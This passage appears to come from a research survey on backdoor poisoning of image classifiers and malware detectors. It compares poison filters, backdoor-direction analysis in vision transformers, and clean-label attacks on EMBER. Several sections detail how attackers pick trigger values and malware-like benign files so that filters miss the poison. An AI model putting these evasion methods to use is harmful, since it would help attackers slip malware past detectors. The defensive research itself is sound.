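Against targeted attacks without a trigger, SAGE found at least 480 of 500 poisoned CIFAR-10 images on average and removed fewer than 1,000 images in total. The attacks then succeeded at most 5% of the time. SAGE was less effective against backdoors, reducing the success rates of four clean-label attacks from between 90% and 94% to between 13% and 46%. FLARE reduced all four rates further, but the retrained networks had a clean accuracy of only 46% to 55%. Han and colleagues did not test an adaptive attack, but they note that an attacker could make the poisoned images less alike so that two examples no longer represent the rest.

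Their method still needs the verified labels to be right, and SCR, Beatrix and several filters described below need entirely clean sets of trusted images. Han and colleagues cite experiments in which five defences failed even when less than 1% of their trusted images were poisoned. For one of them, a single poisoned image among 100 made the results worse than chance. In the same work, professional annotators missed more than 86% of the poisoned images in clean-label attacks, so inspecting the images by eye is not enough. Tang and colleagues' tests suggest that SCAn is less sensitive to poisoned images in its trusted set.

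### How quickly the network learns each sample

A network often finds it easier to learn a trigger that always comes with the same label than to learn what a bird looks like. Anti-backdoor learning, a method from 2021, relies on this and needs no trusted images. It trains a network for 20 epochs, or passes through the data, and isolates the 1% of samples with the lowest loss. It then trains further on the rest before training the network to misclassify the isolated samples. This breaks the link between trigger and label, so the method needs to isolate only some of the poisoned samples.

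Zhao and Wressnegger (2025), in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, found that this kind of training can lower clean accuracy, and they use learning speed to filter the data instead. Their filter, HARVEY, deliberately trains a model that knows the backdoor and little else:

1. Train a network on all the data and take the half with the lowest loss as suspicious.
2. Train a new model on the suspicious half and make it unlearn the other half.
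3. Mark a sample as poisoned if this model gives its label a probability above one half. Continue training on the most suspicious half of the marked samples, and repeat for 20 rounds.
4. Use the model from the first round to rescue clean images of the target class, which the final model tends to mark as well.
5. Train a fresh network on everything that remains.

The loss in these steps is $C\,(1-p(y\mid x))$, where $p(y\mid x)$ is the probability the model gives to the sample's label and $C$ is a constant. Since the loss can't exceed $C$, the threshold $C/2$ corresponds to a probability of one half and needs no tuning for each attack.

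Across six attacks on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 network, HARVEY removed an average of 99.7% of the poisoned images, but about a third of the images it removed were clean. After retraining, attacks succeeded at most 1.2% of the time, and clean accuracy was at most 0.73 percentage points below that of the undefended network. With anti-backdoor learning, attacks succeeded 11.2% of the time on average, and accuracy fell by about five points. Zhao and Wressnegger also tested HARVEY against an attacker who makes many copies of one clean image so that the network learns it as fast as the trigger. Attack success stayed below 3%, but clean accuracy fell to between 88% and 92%.

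Most of these tests used a 10% poisoning rate, or 5,000 images, which gives the network plenty of examples to learn the trigger quickly. None used Adaptive-Blend or Adaptive-Patch, two attacks in which some triggered images keep their correct labels. The network should learn the trigger more slowly in these attacks, because the trigger doesn't always come with the target label.

Methods based on training trajectories use information from more of the training process. One, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, records each sample's loss throughout training and analyses the frequencies in the loss curve. It can detect differences in how the loss changes as well as how soon it falls, but it still assumes that the network learns poisoned samples differently from clean ones.

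### Training that spares only the poison

A defender who controls training can also try to make poisoned samples easier to detect. In confusion training, the defender adds trusted images with random false labels to the suspect data. The false labels contradict what the network would normally learn about classes such as birds or trucks, so it can no longer fit the clean samples. The added images don't contain the trigger, so the network still associates it with the target class. Suspect samples whose assigned labels the network still predicts are probably poisoned.

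Confusion training assumes that the trigger can predict the label without the rest of the image. In Yang and colleagues' comparison, it found none of the poisoned samples in six of the 30 tests and at least 77% of them in the others. Against the Adaptive-Blend attack, it found none on CIFAR-10 but 98.6% on CIFAR-100.

ASSET trains a network to alternately reduce the loss on the trusted images and increase it on the whole suspect dataset. For clean suspect images, the two effects roughly cancel because the trusted images resemble them. Nothing in the trusted set offsets the increase for poisoned images, so their loss rises. If the trusted images poorly match the suspect data, the effects don't cancel for clean images either.

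### Predictions that resist disturbance

Another group of methods tests how firmly a trigger controls the prediction. STRIP mixes a suspect image with others and flags it if the average entropy of the predictions is low. SCALE-UP multiplies all the pixel values by increasing factors and counts how often the predicted class stays the same. IBD-PSC (2024) amplifies the network's parameters instead of the pixels. These methods were designed mainly for input screening, but a defender can also apply them to training images. Object detectors need modified versions because one image produces many predictions.

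Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *RPP*, add Gaussian noise $\epsilon$ to the image and measure how much the predicted probabilities move:

$$\Delta(x)=\frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\max_k\big|p_k(x)-p_k(x+\epsilon_j)\big|.$$

The method uses $J=3$ noisy copies of each image. The defender computes the same score for 100 trusted images and flags every suspect image whose score is at or below the sixth-lowest trusted score.

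Lin and colleagues describe the filter as certified, meaning that it has mathematical guarantees, one of which limits false positives. If a clean suspect image is equally likely to take any place in the ranking among the trusted ones, it falls into the lowest six places about 6% of the time. But the measured false positive rate was as high as 31%, possibly because the network has trained on the suspect images and not on the trusted ones, which would make its predictions for suspect images steadier.

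The proof doesn't establish the other guarantee, that RPP will catch any triggered image if the trigger is large enough. It shows that noise changes the prediction for a triggered image by at least a certain amount, but RPP flags an image only if the change is small. If a backdoor worked only for an exact copy of the trigger, the network could meet the theorem's conditions and still stop predicting the target class under noise. RPP would then miss the image however large the trigger was. Lin and colleagues' certification rates of 84.5% to 100% are better read as experimental results for a particular trigger.

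As an ordinary filter, RPP did well on adaptive attacks. On a slightly unbalanced version of CIFAR-10, it caught 87.4% of Adaptive-Patch's poison and 86.7% of Adaptive-Blend's, with false positive rates of 4.9% and 11.2%. The same experiments also tested older filters. Spectral signatures caught 11.7% and 16.1% of the poison, close to the 10.0% and 13.3% that Qi and colleagues found. Activation clustering caught about 21% on each attack, where Qi and colleagues found zero, but it also flagged 17.3% and 12.6% of the clean images, so it did little better than random selection.

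STRIP's results differ more. It caught 85.4% of Adaptive-Patch's poisoned samples at a 24% false positive rate in Lin and colleagues' experiments, but only 21.3% at a 10% rate in Qi and colleagues'. The looser threshold explains part of the gap. Lin and colleagues also required every attack to succeed more than 90% of the time, while Qi and colleagues' Adaptive-Blend succeeded only 76.5% of the time. A more reliable backdoor is likely to be more stable when inputs are perturbed.

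### When one class is much larger than the others

Lin and colleagues focus mainly on data in which some classes are much rarer than others, as is common with road signs and medical scans. Their attacker puts a trigger on images of rare classes and labels them as the most common class. A network trained on unbalanced data already tends to choose the common class when uncertain, so the same number of poisoned images produces a higher attack success rate than it would with balanced data.

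Class imbalance also makes poison harder to find. On handwritten digits with a BadNets trigger, activation clustering caught 61.8% of the poison when the target class was twice the size of each of the others, and 31.5% when it was 100 times the size. SCALE-UP caught all the poison at 100 to 1, but it also flagged 84.3% of the clean images. If the network predicts the common class for almost everything, its predictions on clean images hardly change under disturbance, just like those on poisoned images. RPP's threshold therefore drops from about 0.5 on balanced data to about 0.001 when the ratio is 200 to 1.

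RPP sets a new threshold for each dataset, which only partly solves the problem. At a class imbalance of 100 to 1 on CIFAR-10, it caught between 52% and 100% of the poison, depending on the attack. Lin and colleagues also tested an attacker who mislabels 80% of the triggered images and leaves correct labels on the rest, adding noise to their triggers. RPP's true positive rate was 90.0% on balanced data and 59.7% at 200 to 1, where it also flagged 26.4% of the clean images. A weak trigger at a 10% poisoning rate lowered the true positive rate from 99.7% to 46.5%.

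### What a good filter leaves behind

Suppose that 150 of 50,000 training images are poisoned, as in Qi and colleagues' experiments, and that a filter has a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 5%. The filter removes 142 or 143 poisoned images and about 2,490 clean ones, so roughly 19 of every 20 images it removes are clean. It misses seven or eight poisoned images.

Whether seven or eight leftover poisoned images are enough for a backdoor depends mostly on the trigger. Lukas and Kerschbaum achieved a 69% success rate by putting a visible patch on only five CIFAR-10 images, so seven or eight could be plenty. In Qi and colleagues' experiments, Adaptive-Blend reached 18.1% with 50 mislabelled images, so seven or eight would probably have no effect. The triggers that are hardest to find tend to need more images, but a filter is also unlikely to catch 95% of those images.

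Zhao and Wressnegger's results show that the number of poisoned images a method misses is, by itself, a poor predictor of how often the attack succeeds. HARVEY missed about 73 of 5,000 images poisoned with WaNet, which slightly warps the picture, and the attack then succeeded 1.2% of the time. D-ST, a competing method, missed about 70 of 5,000 images poisoned with a faint blended pattern, and that attack succeeded 55.5% of the time. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because D-ST also uses the images it flags to train its feature extractor.

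A filter tends to miss the poisoned images in which the trigger has the least effect on the network, so the poisoned images that remain aren't a random sample, and they may also contribute least to a new backdoor. The safest check is to retrain and measure attack success, but that requires knowing the trigger. A real defender wouldn't know it and would need to inspect the new model for an unknown trigger. At its average true positive rate, SCR would be expected to leave fewer than one of the 150 poisoned images, but Yang and colleagues measured that rate on poison that was at least three times as common within its class.

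### How common tests flatter a defence

Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences published between 2018 and 2025. More than 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, or on CIFAR-10, while only about 20% were tested on ImageNet-1K, which has over a million photographs. Most tests used visible triggers and false labels, and the newest of the five most popular attacks dated from 2021. Few papers reported how long a defence took to run or how it affected unpoisoned data. The review's introduction states that researchers almost never test defences against adaptive attackers, but its own count shows that about 58% of the papers did.

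Abad and colleagues then ran around 2,800 experiments. Several defences that worked on digits failed on larger datasets, either because the backdoor survived or because clean accuracy collapsed. On ImageNet-1K, only Meta-Sift, which selects a small subset of the data that it judges to be clean, kept attack success near zero with a clean accuracy of roughly 66% to 80%. Han and colleagues had instead used Meta-Sift's ranking to remove the 1,000 most suspicious images, which caught at most 105 of 500 poisoned ones on average. How well Meta-Sift appears to work can therefore depend heavily on whether it is used to select clean data or to find poisoned data.

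Yang and colleagues' comparison avoids some of these problems because it includes four clean-label attacks, unpoisoned data and retraining. But it includes only attacks with a success rate above 80%, and Lin and colleagues set the threshold at 90%. These thresholds exclude weak backdoors, which Lukas and Kerschbaum found harder to detect in finished models. The usual poisoning rates also exclude some attacks that are hard to detect. Abad and colleagues found that rates of 1% and 5% were the most common and that only about 5% of papers used 0.5%, which is still higher than the 0.3% at which Adaptive-Blend evaded SPECTRE.

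## The backdoor as a direction in a vision transformer

Poison filters have to work when the trigger is unknown, but a researcher who knows it can measure its effect on latent space directly, by passing the same images through a model with and without the trigger added. In *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026) did this with backdoored models from a public benchmark.

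A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and turns each patch into a vector called a token. It also has a class token, which doesn't correspond to any patch. In these models, the tokens pass through 12 blocks. In each block, an attention layer moves information between tokens, and a small network then processes each token separately. Both add their output to the token's vector, so the vector is a running sum of the layers' outputs. After the last block, the decision layer uses only the class token.

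Let $h^l(x)$ be the activations after layer $l$ for image $x$, and let $T$ insert the trigger. The backdoor direction is the average change over $n$ images:

$$r^l = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(h^l(T(x_i))-h^l(x_i)\big).$$

Karayalçin and colleagues computed one version of the direction from the class token alone and another from all the tokens joined into one long vector, which allows the trigger's effect to differ by position. Computing either version requires the trigger, so they present the method as a way to study backdoors, not as a defence.

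This direction differs from the $\Delta$ in the covariance formula, which compares poisoned images with real members of the target class. In the invented stop-sign example, the sticker moves an average stop sign from (5,1) to (5,9), so the backdoor direction is (0,8). $\Delta$ is the difference between the stickered signs and the real speed-limit signs, which is (4,4).

### Adding and removing the direction

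If the direction controls the backdoor, adding it to a clean image's activations should have the same effect as the trigger, and removing it should disable the trigger. To remove it permanently, Karayalçin and colleagues scaled the direction to length 1 and edited every weight matrix $W$ that writes to the tokens:

$$W' = W-\hat r\,\hat r^\top W.$$

After this edit, the outputs of those matrices have no component along $\hat r$. The table gives averages, in per cent, for the 33 models in which the attack originally succeeded at least 90% of the time. The third column shows the percentage of clean images that the model assigned to the target class after the all-token direction was added.

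| Dataset | Attack success | Success of adding the direction | Attack success after removal | Clean accuracy | Clean accuracy after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 97.6 | 96.5 | 0.3 | 95.4 | 93.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 96.9 | 87.5 | 15.9 | 78.6 | 78.0 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 99.0 | 99.5 | 1.3 | 70.7 | 70.4 |
| All 33 models | 97.7 | 93.7 | 6.7 | 82.8 | 82.0 |

The main exception was Blend on CIFAR-100. At a 5% poisoning rate, editing the weights reduced its success rate only from 99.5% to 53.9%. Changing the activations of triggered images worked less well than editing the weights. On average, subtracting the all-token direction restored the correct label for 53.8% of triggered images and subtracting the class-token direction restored it for 21.3%, compared with 64.7% after the weight edit.

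Clean accuracy falls only slightly overall, but much more in the target class. On CIFAR-100 with 5% poison, the edit reduced the share of target-class images that the model recognised from 75% to 14% for WaNet, and from 90% to zero for TrojanNN, which uses a patch designed to excite particular neurons. Overall accuracy barely changes because one class in a hundred contributes at most one percentage point to it. TrojanNN's attack success also fell to zero, but this is less impressive if the model no longer recognises the target class at all.

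In the stop-sign example, removing the direction (0,8) sets the second coordinate of every sign to zero. This disables the sticker, but it also removes all the detector's evidence for speed-limit signs. The edit is harmless only if the trigger has its own direction, as it seemed to with the trigger neurons in *BadNets*. In practice, a backdoor direction can contain both a response to the trigger and ordinary evidence for the target class.

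A similar problem arises in language models. Sparse autoencoders break a model's activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Research from September 2026 found that the features that detect a trigger often do not control the behaviour it causes, so finding such a feature is not enough to disable the backdoor. In February 2026, researchers found that triggers that make a model switch languages reuse circuits the model already has. Deleting those circuits could also damage normal behaviour.

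### Where the trigger takes effect

Karayalçin and colleagues also added and subtracted the direction at one layer at a time. For fixed triggers, such as a patch or a blended picture, the all-token direction worked best in the earliest layers. There, each token still mainly describes its own image patch, and a fixed trigger changes the same image patches in much the same way each time. Triggers that vary between images, such as WaNet's warping, lack this constant effect in the early layers, so adding one fixed vector there worked less well than using the trigger itself.

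The class-token direction had almost no effect in early layers, but its success rate then rose sharply over two or three layers, evidently once the attention layers had carried the trigger's signal to the class token. For SSBA, which hides a different faint pattern in each image, the rise began around the fifth or sixth layer on all three datasets. Faint triggers generally reached the class token earlier than visible ones. Karayalçin and colleagues suggest this is because the model can recognise a faint disturbance separately in every patch, whereas a fixed picture looks different in each patch and so needs several recognisers.

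This difference led Karayalçin and colleagues to a way of inspecting models that needs neither images nor the trigger. It checks whether the early layers' weights write unusually strongly towards one class's weights in the decision layer. The check easily found WaNet and BPP, a trigger that reduces the number of colours in an image. Results for SSBA were often borderline, and the check failed on patch triggers. They expect that an attacker who controls training could evade it fairly easily.

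### Correcting an input while the model runs

Some systems cannot reject a suspicious input. A car, for example, still has to respond to a road sign with a sticker on it. In *Kill it with FIRE*, Ahlers, Passon and colleagues (2026) therefore subtract an estimated backdoor direction $\hat b_\ell$ from the latent vector at layer $\ell$ and pass the result through the rest of the network, without changing the model's weights. FIRE relies on a separate screening method to flag the inputs that need correcting.

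Ahlers and colleagues first tested the idea with known triggers, computing each direction from 100 pairs of images. Their models were convolutional networks, not transformers. The table shows percentage accuracy on triggered CIFAR-10 images after subtraction at five depths. Depth 0 is after the first convolutional layer and depth 4 is after the last block. InputAware generates a separate trigger for each image.

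| Attack | Clean accuracy | No correction | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 91.8 | 5.3 | 91.1 | 91.7 | 91.6 | 91.3 | 78.6 |
| Blend | 93.6 | 0.2 | 93.0 | 90.2 | 78.8 | 67.6 | 50.6 |
| WaNet | 91.2 | 3.9 | 13.3 | 7.3 | 89.7 | 87.4 | 60.0 |
| InputAware | 91.3 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 4.2 | 8.8 | 22.4 | 88.1 |

A single direction describes each of these backdoors well, but only at the right depth. With the direction taken at the best depth, accuracy on triggered images came to within one point of clean accuracy in 10 of the 21 combinations of attack, dataset and network. The largest gap was 13.4 points, for InputAware on German traffic signs.

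For three of the four attacks in the table, correction worked less well at depth 4, close to the latent space that most poison filters use. Ahlers and colleagues attribute this to later layers discarding details of the original image. Once the network represents a triggered plane as a bird, subtracting the trigger's average effect can't restore the discarded evidence of a plane. For InputAware, however, a consistent direction appears only at the end of the network.

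When the trigger is unknown, FIRE averages two estimates of the direction from the flagged inputs. One is the difference between the mean latent vector of the flagged inputs and that of 100 clean images. The other is the average change in the latent vector when FIRE blurs the flagged inputs and alters their colours, which tends to damage a trigger more than the object in the picture. FIRE then tries the layers from early to late and returns the first label that differs from the original prediction.

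Across the 21 combinations, FIRE's accuracy was between 4% and 85% on the first flagged input and between 42% and 89% on the tenth. More examples did not always help, since accuracy fell between the first and tenth inputs for three attacks on traffic signs. On the tenth input, FIRE was more accurate in every case than ZIP, which uses an image-generating model to clean the input. FIRE took 12 to 26 milliseconds per image, while ZIP took about 1.4 to 1.5 seconds.

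FIRE tolerated some errors in screening. When a fifth of the flagged inputs were clean, average accuracy on the tenth triggered input fell by about four points. This figure leaves out the clean images, which may fare worse because FIRE keeps trying layers until the label changes, so it can replace a correct label with a wrong one.

### Estimating the shift from clean images

Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, try to recover the trigger's effect without any triggered inputs. The "trigger-activated changes" in the title are the average differences in activation with and without the trigger, the same quantity as the backdoor direction. For each class $k$, they look for the shortest shift $s_k$ that would send every clean image to that class:

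$$\min_{s_k}\;\tfrac12\|s_k\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad (w_k-w_j)^\top(h_i+s_k)\ge 0\;\text{ for all } i \text{ and all } j\ne k.$$

Here $h_i$ is the latent vector of clean image $i$, and $w_j$ is the decision layer's weight vector for class $j$. For each rival class, only the image hardest to move matters, so the problem reduces to one constraint per rival class and is easy to solve.

A backdoor needs a short route from every other class to the target class, so the target class should have an unusually small $\|s_k\|$. Iwahana and colleagues measure how many standard deviations each class's $\|s_k\|$ lies from the average over all classes. On CIFAR-10, the poisoned class scored between −2.35 and −2.92 under six attacks, below their threshold of −2. The lowest score in an unpoisoned model was −1.48. The method also identified the poisoned class in all their tests on traffic signs and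 Tiny ImageNet.

This test can't work for a binary detector. With $C$ classes, the lowest possible score is $-\sqrt{C-1}$, which is −1 for two classes, and a score below −2 requires at least six classes.

The shortest shift may also differ from the one the trigger causes. In the stop-sign example, a shift of (−2.5, 2.5) is enough to bring every clean stop sign to the boundary, while the sticker causes a shift of (0, 8). In Iwahana and colleagues' networks, however, the estimated and actual changes were strongly correlated across neurons.

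The defense removes the backdoor by fine-tuning the network on trusted images so that it still classifies each image correctly when the estimated shift is added to the image's latent vector. With trusted images equal to 5% of the training data, this reduced average attack success on CIFAR-10 from 99.7% to 2.4%, while clean accuracy fell from 93.7% to 92.2%. FT-SAM, an existing fine-tuning method, did slightly better on both measures on CIFAR-10, but on traffic signs attacks still succeeded 34.1% of the time on average, compared with 2.4% for the new method.

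The repair does not depend entirely on finding the target class. When Iwahana and colleagues used the shift for a randomly chosen class at each training step, average attack success on CIFAR-10 was 4.7% and clean accuracy was 90.6%. This version might therefore suit a yes-or-no detector, though they didn't test one. Their main experiments used a 10% poisoning rate and a single target class, so they don't show how well the method works when poisoned data is rare or a model has several backdoors.

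### Other triggers that reach the same region

A network maps many different images to similar latent vectors, so a repair that disables the original trigger may leave other ways to activate the backdoor. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) searched for such alternatives in two convolutional networks. They first computed the backdoor direction and added it to the latent vectors of 100 clean images, which raised the average probability of the target class from about 7% to nearly 100%.

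They then looked for small pixel changes, different for each image, that made the network choose the target class and also moved the latent vector along the backdoor direction. They repeated the search after repairing the networks with two methods. BAN fine-tunes a network while disturbing its neurons, and NAD trains it to imitate the internal attention patterns of a clean network. These are the attack success rates on CIFAR-10, in per cent:

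| Original attack | Original trigger after BAN | Alternative triggers after BAN | Original trigger after NAD | Alternative triggers after NAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 11.7 | 80.9 | 8.9 | 63.4 |
| WaNet | 8.6 | 82.0 | 10.4 | 68.1 |
| Blend | 9.4 | 87.5 | 7.9 | 79.1 |
| InputAware | 21.1 | 74.2 | 10.4 | 85.0 |

Abad, Franch and colleagues conclude that the repairs disconnect the original trigger but leave the backdoor region in place. The evidence for this is incomplete, because ordinary networks are also vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes optimised to cause a particular error. A standard search for adversarial examples that ignored the backdoor direction reached the target class for 97% to 99% of images under three of the four attacks, even with smaller pixel changes. The paper does not report how often a targeted search succeeds on networks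 that never had a backdoor, so it is unclear how much of the remaining vulnerability comes from the poisoning.

Movement along the backdoor direction isn't conclusive either, because the search rewards it and the direction also raises the target class's score in the decision layer. Any change that raises the network's bird score for an image of a plane could therefore move the image's latent vector the same way.

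Karayalçin and colleagues' tests on transformers are more informative because their search for adversarial examples did not optimize for the target class or the backdoor direction. On CIFAR-100 with 10% poison, the search moved 1,327 of 3,200 clean images into the target class of the model with the BPP backdoor. In a middle layer, the changes to these images had an average cosine similarity of 0.84 with the backdoor direction, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. The average was 0.21 for images that ended up in other classes.

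WaNet showed a similar contrast, although only 128 images reached its target class. With BadNets, 243 images reached the target class, but their similarity was 0.08, no higher than for the other images. Small pixel changes therefore seem able to activate backdoors with faint triggers. When the trigger is a patch, such changes may move images into the target class without activating the backdoor.

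### Neural collapse

These experiments show how a trigger moves a latent vector in a trained model. Training also changes how tightly the vectors in each class cluster. If training continues after a network classifies all its training data correctly, the network tends toward a state called neural collapse. In this state, the vectors in each class contract around their mean. The class means become equally long and equally far apart in angle when measured from their common centre, and the decision layer's weights line up with them. Choosing a class then amounts to finding the nearest class mean. In practice, networks reach this state to varying degrees.

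A backdoor disturbs this symmetry, because the target class must also include triggered images from every other class. *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (Gu, Javidi and colleagues, 2024) compared clean and backdoored networks, counting poisoned images as members of the target class. Lower values in the table mean more complete collapse, and the percentages in the headings are poisoning rates.

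| Measure | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, 5% | Traffic signs, clean | Traffic signs, 5% | Traffic signs, 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread within classes relative to spread between them | 0.892 | 0.883 | 0.157 | 1.348 | 5.062 |
| Variation in the length of the decision layer's weight vectors | 0.009 | 0.053 | 0.180 | 0.217 | 0.280 |
| Mismatch between weights and class means | 0.017 | 0.025 | 0.142 | 0.175 | 0.238 |
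| Share of samples where the nearest class mean disagrees with the network | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.017 | 0.168 |

On traffic signs, the backdoored networks collapsed much less. On CIFAR-100, the classes were about as tight with 5% poison as without it, and Gu, Javidi and colleagues found no clear difference on CIFAR-10 either. The weights in the decision layer give a more consistent signal. On CIFAR-10, the target class had a shorter weight vector than the other classes. To repair a backdoored network, the researchers therefore replace the decision layer with perfectly symmetrical weights, freeze it, and fine-tune the rest of the network on clean data.

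On traffic signs, the poisoning also disrupted the latent vectors of classes other than the target. The last measure gives each of the 43 classes equal weight, so a single class can contribute at most 0.023, but the value with 20% poison is 0.168.

A 2026 account of neural collapse describes training as pulling poisoned samples towards the target-class mean. This is compatible with the earlier finding by Gu, Javidi and colleagues that backdoored networks collapse less than clean ones. They measured how tight and symmetrical all the classes had become, and poisoned samples can move towards the target-class mean while the network as a whole remains less collapsed. The two would conflict only if the pull were so complete that backdoored networks ended up as collapsed as clean ones, which did not happen on traffic signs.

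Collapse towards the class mean makes poison harder for a filter to find only if the gap between the clean and poisoned samples shrinks faster than the variation within each group. If all the samples in a class move towards its mean by the same proportion, the gap and the variation shrink equally. The silhouette score then stays the same, as does the separation that SPECTRE and SCAn measure relative to ordinary variation.

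## Malware detectors trained on public file feeds

A company that trains a malware detector needs far more files than it can collect itself. Severi, Meyer and colleagues (2020), in *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers*, estimate that it needs tens to hundreds of millions, mainly because harmless software is so varied. Companies therefore often get files from shared feeds such as VirusTotal, where anyone can upload a file for dozens of antivirus engines to scan. The engines' verdicts become the training labels. Because malware keeps changing, companies also have to retrain regularly on new files, which gives an attacker repeated chances to add their own.

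An attacker who uses such a feed can choose the files but doesn't assign the labels, so Severi and colleagues study clean-label backdoors. The attacker adds a trigger to harmless programs and uploads them, and the antivirus engines correctly label them benign. After a company has trained a detector on these programs, the attacker puts the same trigger into malware so that the detector classifies it as benign.

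### What happened on VirusTotal in 2020

MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, lists one real incident in ATLAS, its catalogue of attacks on AI systems, and it is the ransomware case that NIST also mentions. In 2020, researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one ransomware family. They found that someone had uploaded many samples to VirusTotal in a short time. The uploader had used a public tool to rewrite an original file into many variants, which had equivalent text strings, the same compile time and code that was 74% to 98% similar. Most of the variants no longer ran, but several antivirus vendors still classified them as that ransomware.

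The incident shows that a stranger can put mass-produced files into a shared feed and that vendors will label them. There is much less evidence that any detector got worse. MITRE states that the variants poisoned the data used to train machine-learning models, but it gives no measurements, names no affected vendor and lists no references. Since nobody has identified the uploader, the motive NIST gives is also an inference.

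### A trigger in harmless programs

Severi and colleagues tested their attack on EMBER, a public dataset that describes each Windows program by 2,351 features, such as file size and number of sections. The training set has 600,000 labelled programs, half of them malicious. They attacked a LightGBM detector, which combines 100 decision trees, and EmberNN, a neural network with four layers.

To choose the trigger, they used SHAP, a method that divides a model's output for one file among the file's features. Features with positive scores push the decision towards "malware", and those with negative scores push it towards "benign". Over many files, the scores show which features have the most influence and where the detector has little evidence for either label. The trigger is a set of values for a few influential features. Rare values give the attacker more influence over the detector, because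 few clean files contain them and counteract the poisoned files. Values that already occur together in many harmless programs give the attacker less influence but make the poisoned files harder to distinguish from clean ones.

With 6,000 poisoned programs, 1% of the training set, the best eight-feature trigger let more than 97% of triggered malware evade LightGBM. At a poisoning rate of 0.25%, more than half still evaded detection. EmberNN was harder to attack and required larger triggers, which succeeded about 95% of the time with 32 features and 99% with 128. LightGBM's accuracy on files without the trigger changed by less than 0.1% on average.

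These results assume that the attacker can set any feature to any value found in benign files. In a real program, many features depend on each other or come from hash functions that are hard to control, and Severi and colleagues could reliably change only 17 features. When they altered real files, the harmless programs all kept their benign labels, but only 61% to 66% of the malware still worked. In their attacks on detectors for other file types, a PDF detector trained with 1.5% poison caught only 21% of malware carrying the trigger, and an Android detector trained with 2% poison caught 43%.

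They then tested three poison filters against the 17-feature attack, using each file's 32 most important features. The filters were spectral signatures, density-based clustering, and isolation forest, which splits the data at random and flags points that take few splits to isolate. All figures are percentages.

| Detector | Trigger values | Attack success without a filter | Poison removed by clustering | Poison removed by spectral signatures | Poison removed by isolation forest | Attack success after isolation forest |
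|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | Rare | 40.7 | 63.8 | 16.0 | 100.0 | 0.8 |
| LightGBM | Common combination | 16.8 | 26.8 | 5.5 | 3.4 | 16.3 |
| EmberNN | Rare | 59.0 | 51.3 | 15.1 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| EmberNN | Common combination | 15.4 | 26.8 | 15.1 | 2.9 | 19.7 |

Spectral signatures did no better than random deletion, discarding 45,000 clean benign files (about 15% of the total) and at most 16% of the poison. Clustering discarded between a third and nearly half of the clean benign files. Against the common combinations, it removed a smaller share of the poison than of the clean files.

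Isolation forest removed all the poisoned files with rare values and only 3% to 5% of the clean benign files. But it needed the reduced set of features. With all 2,351, it found only about 1% of the poison. It also failed against poisoned files that used common combinations of values. Severi and colleagues attribute this to the variety of harmless software, which forms many dense groups, so a dense group of poisoned files doesn't stand out.

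The comparison puts spectral signatures at a disadvantage, because Tran and colleagues designed that filter for latent vectors. LightGBM has no latent space, and Severi and colleagues didn't try the filter on EmberNN's latent vectors.

### The choice of values and files

In Severi and colleagues' tests of the filters, the hidden attack was also weak, with a success rate of 15% to 17%. Utomo, Okamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors*, examined this trade-off between stealth and success more closely. They fixed the trigger's features and varied only the values, always with LightGBM and a 1% poisoning rate. They also compared choosing the benign files to poison at random with choosing them by their similarity to malware. Their results on a 2018 version of EMBER are below, in per cent. "Poison found" is the share of poisoned files that isolation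 forest flagged.

| Trigger values | Attack success, random files | Poison found, random files | Attack success, malware-like files | Poison found, malware-like files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 77.7 | 100.0 | 97.9 | 100.0 |
| 95th percentile of each feature | 45.6 | 26.3 | 93.7 | 6.3 |
| Common combination | 46.9 | 0.1 | 86.9 | 0.0 |
| Typical benign file | 5.8 | 0.0 | 42.7 | 0.0 |

An attacker who uses random files has to give up much of the attack's success to avoid the filter, but with malware-like files, the common combination succeeds 86.9% of the time and isolation forest finds none of the poison.

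The choice of files mattered even more on newer data. On 64-bit Windows programs from the 2024 version of EMBER, attacks using rare values succeeded 15.7% of the time with random files and 99.1% of the time with malware-like ones.

Malware-like files probably work better because the detector is more likely to learn the trigger from them. An ordinary harmless program already looks benign, so the detector can fit its label without using the trigger. If a harmless program looks like malware, the trigger is one of the few features the detector can use to fit the benign label.

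Utomo and colleagues changed only feature values and did not alter real programs. Although they limited the trigger to features that an attacker could plausibly change, some combinations of values may be impossible to build into working malware. Each figure is an average of three runs, and some varied widely between runs.

### Detectors that read raw bytes

EMBER's features come from human experts, while other detectors learn their own from the bytes of a file. D’Onghia, Di Cesare and colleagues (2023), in *Lookin’ Out My Backdoor! Investigating Backdooring Attacks Against DL-driven Malware Detectors*, attacked two of these, the convolutional networks MalConv and AvastNet. They trained both networks on 500,000 files and then poisoned a later update of about 64,000 files.

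A fixed string of bytes made a poor trigger when the labels were correct. Even at a poisoning rate of 30%, at most 8.5% of triggered malware evaded MalConv, compared with 4% after a clean update. AvastNet was more vulnerable, with 39.4% evading it at a poisoning rate of 5%. When the attacker could also falsify labels, about 90% of triggered malware evaded each network, but only at a poisoning rate of 30%. Retraining on a small clean dataset removed these backdoors.

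D'Onghia and colleagues suspect MalConv's pooling layer protects it. This layer keeps only the strongest response in the file to each pattern the network detects. If another part of the program produces a stronger response than the trigger, the trigger doesn't affect the decision.

They therefore defined a trigger in latent space as a few coordinates of the latent vector, 13 in the best attack, with values higher than the averages for both malware and benign files. High values survive the pooling layer. Different bytes can produce them in different files, so the poisoned files don't need to share a recognisable string.

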